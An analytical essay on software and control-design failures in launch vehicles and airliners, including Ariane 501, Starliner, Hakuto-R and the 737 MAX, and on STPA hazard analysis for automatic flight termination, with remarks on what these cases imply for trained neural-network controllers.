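In the Titan IV accident, the safety constraint was that the stage must stay stable while its engine fires. The thruster commands were wrong because the process model incorrectly showed no roll. Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers had included the roll filter for an earlier Milstar satellite because they expected its fuel to slosh, and kept it for consistency after it was no longer needed. Testers did not run their simulations with the filter constant that would be used in flight. Before the launch, engineers at the site noticed strange roll readings and raised them informally, but nobody resolved the question. Aviation Week reported in *Titan IV Flaws* that the investigation pointed to software quality control and testing.

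Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on its first test flight, which carried no crew, in December 2019. The capsule had to set its mission clock from its Atlas V rocket, but it read the time too early in the countdown and its clock was 11 hours off. After separation, its software behaved as if the capsule had reached a later stage of the mission and fired the thrusters repeatedly to hold a precise attitude. This left too little propellant for a docking, although the capsule landed safely two days later. The thruster commands violated the constraint that the capsule keep enough propellant for the mission, but they would have been reasonable at the time its clock showed. Boeing had tested the mission in segments and ended its joint test with the rocket at separation, just before the clock error would have had any visible effect.

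The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lunar lander in April 2023. As the lander descended over the rim of a crater, its radar correctly measured a jump in altitude of about 3 kilometres. Because this reading differed too much from the software's own altitude estimate, the software classed the radar as faulty and ignored it from then on. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It continued its slow descent until it ran out of propellant, and then fell.

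The lander should have been close to the surface before it began that last slow approach, and according to its process model it was. ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review, when a project settles its detailed design. According to the company, its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

Engineers added the rule for ignoring the radar to protect against a broken sensor, and Ariane's shutdown rule to protect against a broken computer. In both accidents, the rule took working equipment out of use.

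### Software outside its original conditions

In both the Ariane 501 and Hakuto-R accidents, the software's owners also took software that suited one set of conditions and used it in another without finding out what assumptions it depended on. Boeing's Delta III, which broke up on its first flight in August 1998, is a third example. Rising and Leveson describe how Boeing adapted the guidance system of the older Delta II and did not identify the new rocket's main pattern of rolling, because that pattern had not been the main one on the Delta II. According to Boeing's account, as Tim Furniss reported it, the control system's attempts to correct a slow rolling oscillation made it worse and used up the hydraulic fluid needed for steering.

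The other accidents fit this pattern less well. Milstar's constant would have been wrong on any flight, and Starliner's software read the wrong time on the first mission it flew. Mars Polar Lander's error came from a gap between two documents. A change of conditions can also affect hardware. An Antares rocket that exploded in 2014 used engines built in the Soviet Union about 40 years earlier, and NASA's investigators found that nobody had thoroughly requalified them for the new vehicle.

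Still, the pattern matters to anyone who trains a controller, because training ties behaviour to a set of conditions more tightly than programming does. A network that has learned to land in simulated light winds may fail in stronger ones, much as the Ariane 4 software failed when it was reused on Ariane 5. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift.

Preventing this kind of accident is harder with a trained network than with hand-written code. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and verify the range of each variable. That is laborious but possible for hand-written code. The range of inputs a trained network can handle depends on its training examples and how it generalised from them, and nobody records that range during training. Ariane's software also detected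 an error, although it responded badly, whereas a network that receives an input unlike anything in its training will usually return an ordinary-looking command. None of the vehicles above had a learned controller, so engineers can use these accidents to decide where to look for problems in trained systems, but not to estimate how often those problems will occur.

### Counting launch failures

Rising and Leveson claim that most modern launch accidents have come from design errors or other factors unrelated to component reliability. They write that earlier accidents were often electrical or mechanical failures, which traditional methods have dealt with successfully. If they are right, an analyst who looks only for broken parts will miss the causes of most modern launch accidents.

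They support this with ten losses or misplaced payloads, chosen for being noteworthy. Nothing had broken beforehand in six of them, including Ariane 501, Delta III, Milstar and a 2018 Ariane 5 launch that put its satellites into an orbit tilted at 20.6 degrees instead of 3 because of a wrong value in its alignment data. In the other four, a part burst, snapped or seized, or propellant froze in a line. Only 60 per cent of the cases therefore clearly fit the point, even though the list was assembled to make it.

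A fairer test would take every failure in some period. The United States had a bad enough run between August 1998 and May 1999 that the president asked for a review of the launch programme, and this gives a small but complete set:

| Launch | What went wrong | Did a part break or jam? |
|---|---|---|
| Titan IVA, August 1998 | Electrical shorts in a damaged wiring harness | Yes |
| Delta III, August 1998 | Control system used up its hydraulic fluid | No |
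| Titan IVB, 9 April 1999 | Two stages of the upper stage did not separate fully | Yes |
| Athena II, 27 April 1999 | Nose fairing did not come off | Yes |
| Titan IVB with Milstar, 30 April 1999 | Wrong constant in the software | No |
| Delta III, May 1999 | Combustion chamber of the upper-stage engine ruptured | Yes |

Software or control design accounts for two of the six accidents. On the Titan IVA, investigators found clear evidence of damaged insulation (SpaceDaily, *Titan Accident Report Released*, 1999). The interim finding on the Titan loss of 9 April was that a connector kept carrying signals when it should have separated (SpaceWar, *Air Force Confirms IUS At Fault on DSP Launch*). A failure modes and effects analysis is meant to catch faults like these.

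Rising and Leveson could reply that they are counting something else. Rising's master's thesis, *Safety-guided design & analysis of space launch vehicles*, includes wrong software specifications, bad interactions between components, and any other design error that does not depend on the reliability of individual parts. A part can break because of a design error. In 2015 a strut inside a Falcon 9 snapped at a fraction of its rated strength. SpaceX called it a manufacturing defect, but NASA's reviewers called it a design error because SpaceX had used an industrial-grade casting in a critical place without adequate screening and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice on safety margins. The US Air Force partly took the same view of the Titan 4 failures in a 1999 release, which Spaceflight Now published as *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship*.

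On the broad definition, most of the six launches might support the claim that most accidents are not component failures, but on the narrow one only two do. The claim therefore depends partly on what counts as a component failure. The narrow count is the relevant one for judging whether older methods miss the danger, because an analyst can put "strut breaks" in a fault tree without knowing who would be to blame. Six launches from one country in the 1990s cannot show whether the causes have changed since, but they do make "most" look doubtful for that period. Some more recent losses also involved hardware problems. ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025, and the company traced the loss to the lander's laser range finder, which delivered usable measurements too late.

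Hindsight also distorts the evidence by singling out the one decision that went wrong. The Ariane board noted that reviewers on a project of that size deal successfully with thousands of potential failures. Accident reports also leave out the successes. The same inertial software had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, and many projects reuse software without a loss, so a list of accidents cannot show how dangerous reuse is.

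Investigators sometimes find errors that had nothing to do with the loss. In the Mars Polar Lander investigation, engineers used a fault tree to guide their search and found a mistake that could have stopped the lander from switching to its spare radio receiver after landing. During the Starliner flight, the clock problem prompted Boeing to recheck other code, and its engineers found an error that might have made the discarded service module hit the capsule. They corrected it a few hours before re-entry. Without the clock problem, they might not have found the error before the capsule returned.

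## Accident investigations: aircraft

The rockets and spacecraft in those inquiries had no crew, whereas airliner designers often rely on pilots to step in when the automation goes wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case in which that reliance failed, because several official bodies examined how engineers and regulators had approved the software as well as how the aircraft crashed.

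### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The software was MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a function in the flight control computer. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces MCAS to the size and position of the MAX's new engines. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small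 wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand.

Pilots normally use the stabilizer for trim, setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a steady push or pull on the control column. MCAS used it to change how heavy the column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the rules had never accounted for that use. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on one of them and did not compare the two. Its authority was also not limited enough to keep the effects of a false reading small.

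The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic replaced the left sensor with a refurbished one that was wrong by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error. MCAS activated on the next flight. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes that flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem, and on his advice the crew cut electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

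The next morning's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. The first activation lasted about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units (one unit is one degree). The pilots trimmed the other way for five seconds, but this brought the stabilizer back only to 4.7. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

### How Boeing judged the risk

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so engineers added low-speed values to the table the software used. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint panel, wrote that a "relatively benign" system had become a "much more aggressive" one.

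The safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that the addition needed no new assessment because high speed was the critical case. As with Ariane 5, engineers had not rechecked the software's assumptions for its new conditions.

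One of those assumptions was that airline pilots would start correcting a malfunction four seconds after it began. Boeing based this prediction on a convention for test pilots. FAA guidance tells them to wait three seconds after recognising a malfunction before they correct it, and manufacturers often allow one second for recognition. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

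The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming. When NASA researchers gave airline pilots abnormal events, the pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they were expecting. The Lion Air crew also had to deal with a control column shaking to warn of a stall and with warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, all set off by the same false reading. Boeing's analysis had not adequately considered what else a failed sensor would set off in the cockpit.

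Boeing also concluded that several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. The Lion Air crew's first correction restored only 0.9 of the 2.3 degrees of trim they had lost.

The probability calculation looks just as weak. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To meet this limit, engineers multiplied the system's failure probability by one in a thousand, a figure for how often an aircraft flies in certain less usual conditions. A failure probability of one in ten thousand would then be low enough, since 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001. The panel objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that using it here was not standard practice. The calculation also counted only failures in those less usual conditions, but both accidents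 began in an ordinary climb after take-off.

### From the sensor to the regulator

The stabilizer and the sensor that measures the angle of attack are at the bottom of the control structure. The flight control computer receives the measurement and commands the stabilizer. The pilots are above the computer. They can trim against it or cut its power, and they depend on their instruments and training to know what it is doing. The airline trains the pilots and maintains the aircraft, using manuals from Boeing, which also designs the software. A unit of Boeing employees approves parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office supervises that unit, and Congress oversees the FAA.

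Feedback was missing at nearly every level. The computer had no second reading to check the false one against. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on the Lion Air aircraft. The crew's manual did not mention MCAS because Boeing had removed the description from the draft. The removal also left the FAA board that judged pilot training without a full understanding of MCAS, so the board could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

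The FAA's engineers had to piece together how MCAS worked from scattered documents. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans. It delegated more as work went on, and also handed over responsibility for MCAS-related safety documents that it had first kept for itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of Boeing aircraft. The panel accepted that delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

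A rule about modified aircraft made the combination easier to miss. Because the MAX was a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, Boeing had to examine each change and the areas affected by it. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but the rule did not cover that dependence because the sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them. Some members of the panel recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

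The congressional staff argue that the regulations must be inadequate, because an aircraft type that complied with them crashed twice. The joint panel was less sure that the aircraft complied with every regulation, and asked the FAA to review several points, including the stall demonstration. In either case, Boeing and the FAA spent years checking documents against rules, and no one assessed MCAS as a complete function.

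### Whether the pilots could have recovered

Investigators disagreed about whether the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing, while American and French investigators accepted Boeing's role but also found pilot error, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, pointed out that Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. It thought a crew could have recovered by managing the event properly with the procedures of the time, as quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

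Even if the NTSB is right, this does little to support Boeing's original safety case, because a crew still lost control after pilots had been given written instructions, though regulators had not required formal training. The instructions were also harder to follow than they sound. A crew who cut power to the stabilizer before restoring the trim must turn a wheel by hand, and the force needed rises with speed and with how far the stabilizer is out of trim. The wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces when the joint panel tried it.

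CAST would treat the pilots' actions as one of several levels to explain. The Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash was closer to this approach, identifying nine contributing factors, as Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610*.

### Whether ordinary failure analysis would have been enough

A sceptic could argue that finding the flaw in MCAS did not require a new theory. A failure modes and effects analysis should include entries such as "angle-of-attack sensor reads too high", and an analyst who traced the effects would have reached MCAS and then the stabilizer.

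Good evidence supports this view. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that Boeing missed an opportunity to use fail-safe principles from official guidance. Boeing also relied on pilots to handle the hazard before trying to design it out, contrary to its own process instructions. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor first among the safety issues it had reviewed. Boeing's redesign includes the ordinary remedy of having MCAS act only if both sensors agree.

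Boeing's engineers had analysed sensor failures, choosing what they considered the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading. They had already rated this combination catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. They never separately examined a false reading from one sensor, which is what happened in both accidents. A more careful analyst could have avoided this mistake using the same methods.

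The analyst would then have had to decide how serious the false reading was, which depended on how the pilots would respond. An analyst who assumed they would respond within four seconds could have found the fault and judged it tolerable. Other parts of Boeing's redesign address this problem. MCAS now activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column.

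STPA would have required the analysts to ask what the pilots knew about MCAS. In Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), most of the regulators' specialists believed STPA would catch such problems more reliably than current practice. An STPA team would still have had to question the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and to repeat its analysis when the low-speed values arrived. The sceptic is right about the sensor, but less convincing about the repeated activations and the crew.

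### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance units on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other by radio, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction while the 757's crew followed their unit's, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

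The units worked as designed, and either set of orders would probably have kept the aircraft apart if everyone had followed it. The controller was covering two workstations alone, and no display showed him the units' orders to the crews. The rules available to pilots did not state clearly enough which order took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the unit.

This accident has no obvious place in a fault tree built from component failures. Analysts could find it more directly with STPA's questions about who has authority under shared control and what each controller knows about the others. Even without STPA, pilots and regulators had reason to ask those questions, because two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in similar circumstances the year before.

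### False data on two Airbus aircraft

The Qantas Airbus A330 that flew from Singapore towards Perth on 7 October 2008 had the redundancy that MCAS lacked. At 37,000 feet it twice pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had begun to send brief, false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The flight control computers compared readings from all three units. When one reading suddenly diverged from the others, the computers ignored it and used earlier values for 1.2 seconds.

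This worked for a single spike. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the false value could pass through the filter, and the computers would lower the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. Australian investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. They could not establish what had triggered the fault in the unit. Comparing sensors is a good remedy for the flaw in MCAS, but it can still fail because the rule for comparing them can also be flawed.

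On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flown by the US airline JetBlue also pitched down without a command. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Airlines had to correct about 6,000 aircraft, most of them by reloading an earlier version of the software. Airbus based the radiation explanation on its own analysis, and the European regulator's emergency order described a malfunction of the flight control computer only as a possible contributing factor.

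### Trained controllers and readable logic

None of these controllers used machine learning, but many of the problems lay in how the software was combined with the aircraft and the people around it, and would matter just as much with a trained controller. A neural network that moved a stabilizer would still need a limit on its authority, and the pilots would still need to know that it was there and what it was doing. If a neural network shared decisions with an air traffic controller, someone would still have to settle in advance whose order took priority. Pilots would also respond no faster to software that had learned its behaviour.

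Keeping pilots informed might be harder with a neural network, though. Boeing could have explained in a paragraph that MCAS lowers the nose when the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. The designers of a neural network may have no such rule to give pilots, only a description of how the network behaved in tests.

The investigations also relied on software that people could read. Reviewers of the MAX could compare successive sets of requirements and see that the low-speed values were new. On the Qantas A330, investigators could find the filter's 1.2-second period and work out which spikes would get through.

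If a trained neural network had lowered the nose instead, investigators could reproduce the command by rerunning the network, provided they had its exact weights and a record of its exact inputs. They could then vary the inputs to find other patterns that caused a dive. But they would only be sampling the network's behaviour, because they would have no written rule from which to derive every dangerous pattern.

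Correcting the fault in a neural network would also be less predictable. Engineers can change the rule for handling spikes and check which other parts of the program use it. Retraining can alter many weights at once, including some that affect behaviour nobody meant to change. Reloading an earlier version, as airlines did with most of the A320s, would work for a network too, if that version did not have the same fault.

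## Analyses made before flight: launch vehicles and automatic flight termination

Engineers can also use STPA before a flight. Two teams have used it to analyze the decision of whether to destroy a rocket that has strayed off course. The destroy command is irreversible, and either giving or withholding it can cause a loss.

Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches the rocket's position and radios a command to end the flight if necessary. Some launch companies now use an automatic flight termination system, which is equipment on the rocket that can end the flight without a command from the ground. Its software follows rules that engineers wrote, so it is autonomous but not learned.

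### How the equipment decides

Rising and Leveson list the parts of a flight safety system: antennas and receivers, its own batteries, a decision-making unit, and a safe-and-arm device, which prevents the unit from setting off the explosives until someone arms the device. In an automatic system, the decision-making unit must also work out the rocket's position and speed. It can use satellite navigation, inertial sensors or both, preferably separate from those used for steering. If the steering and safety systems shared this equipment, a fault like the one on Ariane 501 could give both of them wrong data.

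The unit uses position and speed to calculate the impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket flying level at 1,000 metres per second, 50 kilometres up, would fall for √(2 × 50,000 / 9.8), or about 101 seconds, and land about 101 kilometres ahead. At twice the speed it would land about 202 kilometres ahead. The impact point can therefore reach a town long before the rocket does.

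Before launch, engineers load a set of flight rules into the unit. Under a typical rule, the unit terminates the flight if the impact point crosses an impact limit, a line drawn on the map to protect people. Another rule covers loss of data. Suppose the impact point is 60 kilometres from the nearest limit and the sharpest possible turn would move it by 3 kilometres per second. The impact point could then reach the limit in 20 seconds, so if the unit loses track of the rocket, it starts a timer of at most 20 seconds and terminates the flight unless good data returns before the timer runs out.

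The ground-commanded version needs a similar timer, but delays use up part of the 20 seconds. If the radio link takes two seconds and the officer needs five to decide, 13 seconds are left. An on-board unit avoids most of that delay and can keep working when the rocket is out of radio contact.

The last part is the arming chain. In Rising and Leveson's example, mission control switches the unit to its active mode late in the countdown and arms the safe-and-arm device, and the unit switches to its own power before take-off. These steps protect the ground crew from an accidental explosion, but if any of them fails, the system can be left inoperative in flight. Termination may mean blowing the tanks open or only stopping the engines.

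### Hazards on both sides

Merladet, Lahoz and colleagues (2024), working with the Brazilian Air Force, analysed flight termination for launches from Alcântara, Brazil's launch centre. Their paper, *Recommendations for Flight Safety Systems Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, covers both the human operator and the on-board unit. They start from three losses: harm to people, property or the environment; loss of the mission, vehicle or payload; and damage to the launch site. They name four hazards: the rocket may cross its safety limits without being destroyed, or the system may destroy it while it is on its proper route, before launch, or just after launch while it is still over the launch centre.

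They then assign 43 responsibilities across the control structure. The human operator has eight and the on-board unit that can replace the operator has nine, so automation moves the decision-making on board without reducing it. Automation does remove equipment on the ground, so the sensors and transmitters have 23 responsibilities in the ground-commanded version and 14 in the automatic one. These totals don't measure risk, since one badly performed responsibility can be enough to cause a loss.

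The team examined a single command, "terminate", and found seven ways it could be unsafe. It is unsafe to withhold the command when the rocket is off its route or when the data-loss timer has run out. It is also unsafe to give the command when the rocket is on its route with good data, still on the ground, or not yet clear of the launch centre, or to give it too late or too early.

Thomas's context tables, applied to these hazards once the rocket has cleared the launch centre, show why the decision is hard:

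| Rocket | Position data | Hazard if terminated | Hazard if not terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its route | Available | Loss of a good rocket | None |
| On its route | Lost for too long | Loss of a good rocket | None |
| Off its route | Available | None | Danger to people |
| Off its route | Lost for too long | None | Danger to people |

The second and fourth rows look the same to the person or program making the decision. The data-loss rule treats both as the fourth, which protects the public but will sometimes destroy a good rocket.

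A similar conflict arises near the pad. One of the team's constraints forbids terminating the rocket over the launch centre, and another requires action when the rocket approaches its safety limits. If the rocket turned towards a town five seconds after lift-off, the designers would have to break one of these constraints. Presumably they would break the first and accept damage to the launch site.

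The team found 32 loss scenarios for the seven unsafe control actions, and another 22 in which the command is not carried out properly or the charges go off without one. In one of these 22, the termination mechanism acts on a signal from an outsider. The 54 scenarios led to 80 recommendations. Several match existing rules, such as those on operator training and hardware reliability. The team cites no matching rule for others, including the recommendation that the mechanism act only on a signal the on-board unit has verified. The team also noticed that neither the Brazilian launch regulations nor the FAA's current ones restrict ground work during lightning, which could set off the charges. It plans to use the results to revise Brazil's regulations and Alcântara's safety manual.

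### The safety officer's judgement

The Brazilian list uses the same seven entries for the operator and the on-board unit, which leaves open whether software can do the officer's job as well. Keller, IJtsma and Newton (2023), in *Examining autonomous flight safety systems from a cognitive systems engineering perspective*, put that question to mission controllers, regulators, engineers and other specialists. Their laboratory at Ohio State University gives the main findings in CSEL's *Journal of Space Safety Engineering Publications*. The researchers identified four assumptions behind automatic termination:

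1. The system is fully autonomous.
2. Someone has done an exhaustive flight safety analysis.
3. The system will respond appropriately to the world.
4. Software can capture the officer's expertise.

The first is doubtful on Rising and Leveson's account, since mission control still arms the system and sets its mode. Diniz, Lahoz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Hazard Analysis Methods applied to Flight Safety Systems*, even suggest a manual override to guard against false triggers. That would again give a person authority over the same command as the automatic system, and someone would have to decide which order takes priority, a question that also arose at Überlingen.

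The second assumption matters more with software than with a person. An officer who meets a situation the analysts left out can still think about it, but the on-board unit just applies the rules it has, as Ariane 501's software did.

The third and fourth are mainly about cases like the one in the second row of the table. If the position data stops but the engine readings look healthy and a camera shows the rocket climbing normally, an experienced officer may suspect the data link. Software will flag the link only if somebody wrote a rule for comparing those sources. But officers also work to written rules, and a procedure that requires termination when the timer runs out leaves them little room for judgement.

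The researchers accept that automatic systems could make commercial launches more viable. They worry about mistaken terminations, which are expensive and can be dangerous. Interviews are a good way to discover such worries, but they cannot show whether software terminates flights by mistake more often than officers do.

Standard human error rates do not help either. Rising and Leveson reproduce a table of rates used in launch risk calculations, in which the chance of a wrong response in the first minute after a major accident is 1. Taken literally, this rate means that an officer with seconds to decide would always be wrong. Rising and Leveson reject these rates because using them means treating mistakes as random and ignoring the quality of the displays.

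### A hypothetical small launcher

Rising and Leveson wanted to show that STPA can guide a design from the beginning, so they devised a hypothetical two-stage rocket for small satellites. They defined five losses, eight hazards and eleven constraints (two of which mean nearly the same thing), and compared three concepts: an expendable rocket launched from the ground, a reusable one, and one dropped from an aircraft.

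The analysts scored each pairing of a hazard with a loss for severity, from 1 to 16, and for "mitigatability", from 1 if designers could eliminate the hazard to 4 if they could only limit the damage. They added the two scores and multiplied the sum by a weight of 10 for harm to people, 5 for the mission, and 1 for property or money, so a higher total is worse. For example, the expendable rocket leaving its flight corridor and killing someone scores 10 × (16 + 2) = 180.

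The published totals are 1,532 for the air-launched rocket, 1,241 for the expendable one and 1,231 for the reusable one. The expendable rocket's total appears to be a mistake, because the entries in the tables add up to 1,214, which would make it the best of the three instead of the second best. The researchers continued with the expendable rocket anyway, so the apparent error did not affect their choice.

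They next analysed the rocket's flight safety system. The part they published lists 37 unsafe control actions, 17 by mission control, 14 by the safety system and six by the first stage, which is included because its acceleration acts on the safety system. The list includes too little push at lift-off and a jolt before it.

They turned the eleven entries about firing the termination devices into eleven constraints. The system must fire when the rocket approaches the edge of its corridor, for instance, and must not fire in test mode. Another constraint forbids firing when debris may hit people, public property or the launch site, which can conflict with the first. (The constraint on lateness also has its inequality sign backwards, so that read literally it forbids a quick response.)

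Their 68 scenarios for these eleven entries are uneven. Some show what STPA adds. In one, the safe-and-arm device appears safe during a test but is armed, and the system fires. In another, an officer who cannot tell what the rocket is doing orders it destroyed when nothing is wrong with it. Many others name a single physical cause, such as dust, a broken connection or a part that fails under vibration, and repeat it under one entry after another. A failure modes and effects analysis would have listed most of these. By the standard of the STPA handbook, much of the list is unfinished.

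The upper-stage engine is a better demonstration because so much of its operation depends on order and timing. The engine has a gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the propellant pumps. Its electronic controller gives seven kinds of command, such as opening or closing a set of valves, and the analysis lists 57 ways these commands can be unsafe. Twelve concern the command to open the gas generator's valves, and each became a constraint. If the controller opens them when there is too little propellant in the pumps, the machinery may spin too fast and break apart. If it opens them when pressure is higher downstream than upstream, fluid can flow backwards into the supply lines.

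In several scenarios, no component fails. The programmers may never be told the right timing, as with the catalyst and the water at the English reactor. A backup controller may send a conflicting command. The software may also mix up its channels and read one sensor as another.

Rising and Leveson then matched possible remedies to the 35 scenarios they had written for the first six entries. Checking that every sensor and valve is connected to the right channel helps with 13 of them, more than any other remedy, and is a practical, easy step for a test team. Nobody built the rocket, so no test or flight could show which scenarios mattered or what the analysis had missed.

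### HTV and the Space Launch System

Two other teams analysed real vehicles. One, a joint project between MIT and Japan's space agency, applied STPA to the HTV, a Japanese cargo craft that astronauts caught with the International Space Station's robotic arm. *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, by Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, describes the project. NASA already had a fault tree for the HTV. According to Rising and Leveson, STPA found every hazard in the tree, along with causes the tree did not contain: crew mistakes, activation commands that arrive late, radio disturbances outside the expected range, and wrong information from the ground station.

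The extra causes are plausible, and most involve people or communication, which fault trees tend to cover poorly. The comparison does not show that NASA had overlooked them, because engineers may deal with crew mistakes through procedures and training and leave them out of the tree. The method's inventor was also among the people who found the extra causes.

The other vehicle was the core stage of NASA's Space Launch System rocket. Before it flew, engineers planned to clamp the stage to a stand and fire its engines. During such a test, they monitor hundreds of measurements, and the engines shut down automatically if one goes outside its limits. Engineers usually derive those limits from reports on how individual parts could fail. Schlegelmilch's *A framework for safe system design in space launch vehicles* applied STPA to the test instead, while Boeing was preparing its own hazard analysis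 with NASA. A conference paper of the same name (Schlegelmilch, 2018) proposed comparing the two approaches in detail.

He concluded that STPA was "versatile and powerful" for this purpose. His summaries of the work do not mention any hazard that the existing reports had missed, so they are better evidence that STPA can be used on a large rocket than that it finds more hazards.

The firing took place in January 2021 and stopped after 67 seconds of a planned eight minutes, when a hydraulic reading crossed a limit that triggered an automatic shutdown. NASA said it had set the limits conservatively for the test and that the stage was undamaged. The shutdown resembles the termination of a good rocket but was much less serious, since NASA could repeat the test two months later.

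No one can show that any of these analyses prevented an accident, because a rocket that flies safely after engineers remove a hazard might have flown safely anyway. Measuring the effect of STPA would require comparing many similar vehicles, some designed with it and some without, and rockets are too few and too different for that. The analyses do provide plausible hazards and requirements that other engineers can inspect, and later flights can reveal some of what is missing from them.

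### Three terminated flights

Rocket Lab's Electron first flew in May 2017, from New Zealand, with safety officials on the ground in charge of flight termination. About four minutes after lift-off, they lost the rocket's position data and ended the flight, as their procedures required. Rocket Lab traced the loss to a contractor's ground equipment, where someone had not turned on error correction for the radio signal. The company's own receivers still had good data, and the rocket was flying normally.

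This case fits the second row of the table. Merladet and colleagues, writing seven years later, count destroying a rocket that is on its route as an unsafe control action only if its trajectory data is available. The Electron command is therefore not on their list, although it led directly to one of their four hazards. The case also supports automation, because an on-board unit with its own navigation would not have depended on the contractor's equipment. Rocket Lab switched fully to an automatic system in December 2019.

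SpaceX's Starship had an automatic flight termination system on its first full flight, in April 2023. After the rocket lost several engines and began to tumble, the system fired its explosive charges, but Starship held together for roughly 40 more seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate. SpaceX acknowledged an unexpected delay and strengthened and retested the system before the next flight.

Here the software gave the right command, but the explosives did too little damage. When Rising and Leveson scored their concepts in 2018, they treated the danger of a rocket leaving its corridor as easy to control because termination systems were "extremely mature and reliable". Their scenarios include devices that do not go off and power that stops too soon, but not charges that explode and leave the rocket in one piece. Fault tree analysis, the older method, has an obvious place for this problem. After the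 Starship flight, Diniz and colleagues drew a fault tree whose top event is that the flight continues after a termination command. An engineer could have drawn the same tree years earlier and asked whether the charges were big enough.

An on-board safety system can act after the ground has lost contact with the vehicle, as it did on Starship's seventh flight in January 2025. A fire broke out in the upper stage, its engines shut down, and SpaceX lost contact a little over eight minutes after launch. According to the company, the rocket had not yet broken any of its flight rules. The safety system later triggered automatically, and the stage broke up about three minutes after the last contact. An officer on the ground would have had no data from the vehicle by then.

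Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and air traffic controllers held or diverted airliners to keep them clear. Rising and Leveson's constraint on debris, read strictly, would have forbidden the command. But the stage was already falling, and without the command it might have come down in larger pieces, with propellant still on board.

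## Comparisons with older hazard-analysis methods

Nobody can count the accidents that a hazard analysis prevents, so researchers usually judge STPA by applying it and an older method to the same system and comparing what the analysts find. Most published comparisons favour STPA, but many come from people who teach it, helped to develop it or had already chosen it for a project. Few were designed in a way that gave the older method much chance of doing better.

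### The regulators' evaluation

The comparison with the most official backing is by Thomas and Van Houdt, sponsored by the FAA. Their report is dated July 2024 and was reissued in May 2025 with a small correction. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from NASA, the European regulator EASA, the Brazilian regulator ANAC, and ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency. More than 80 per cent of the participants had worked on aircraft certification and safety assessment.

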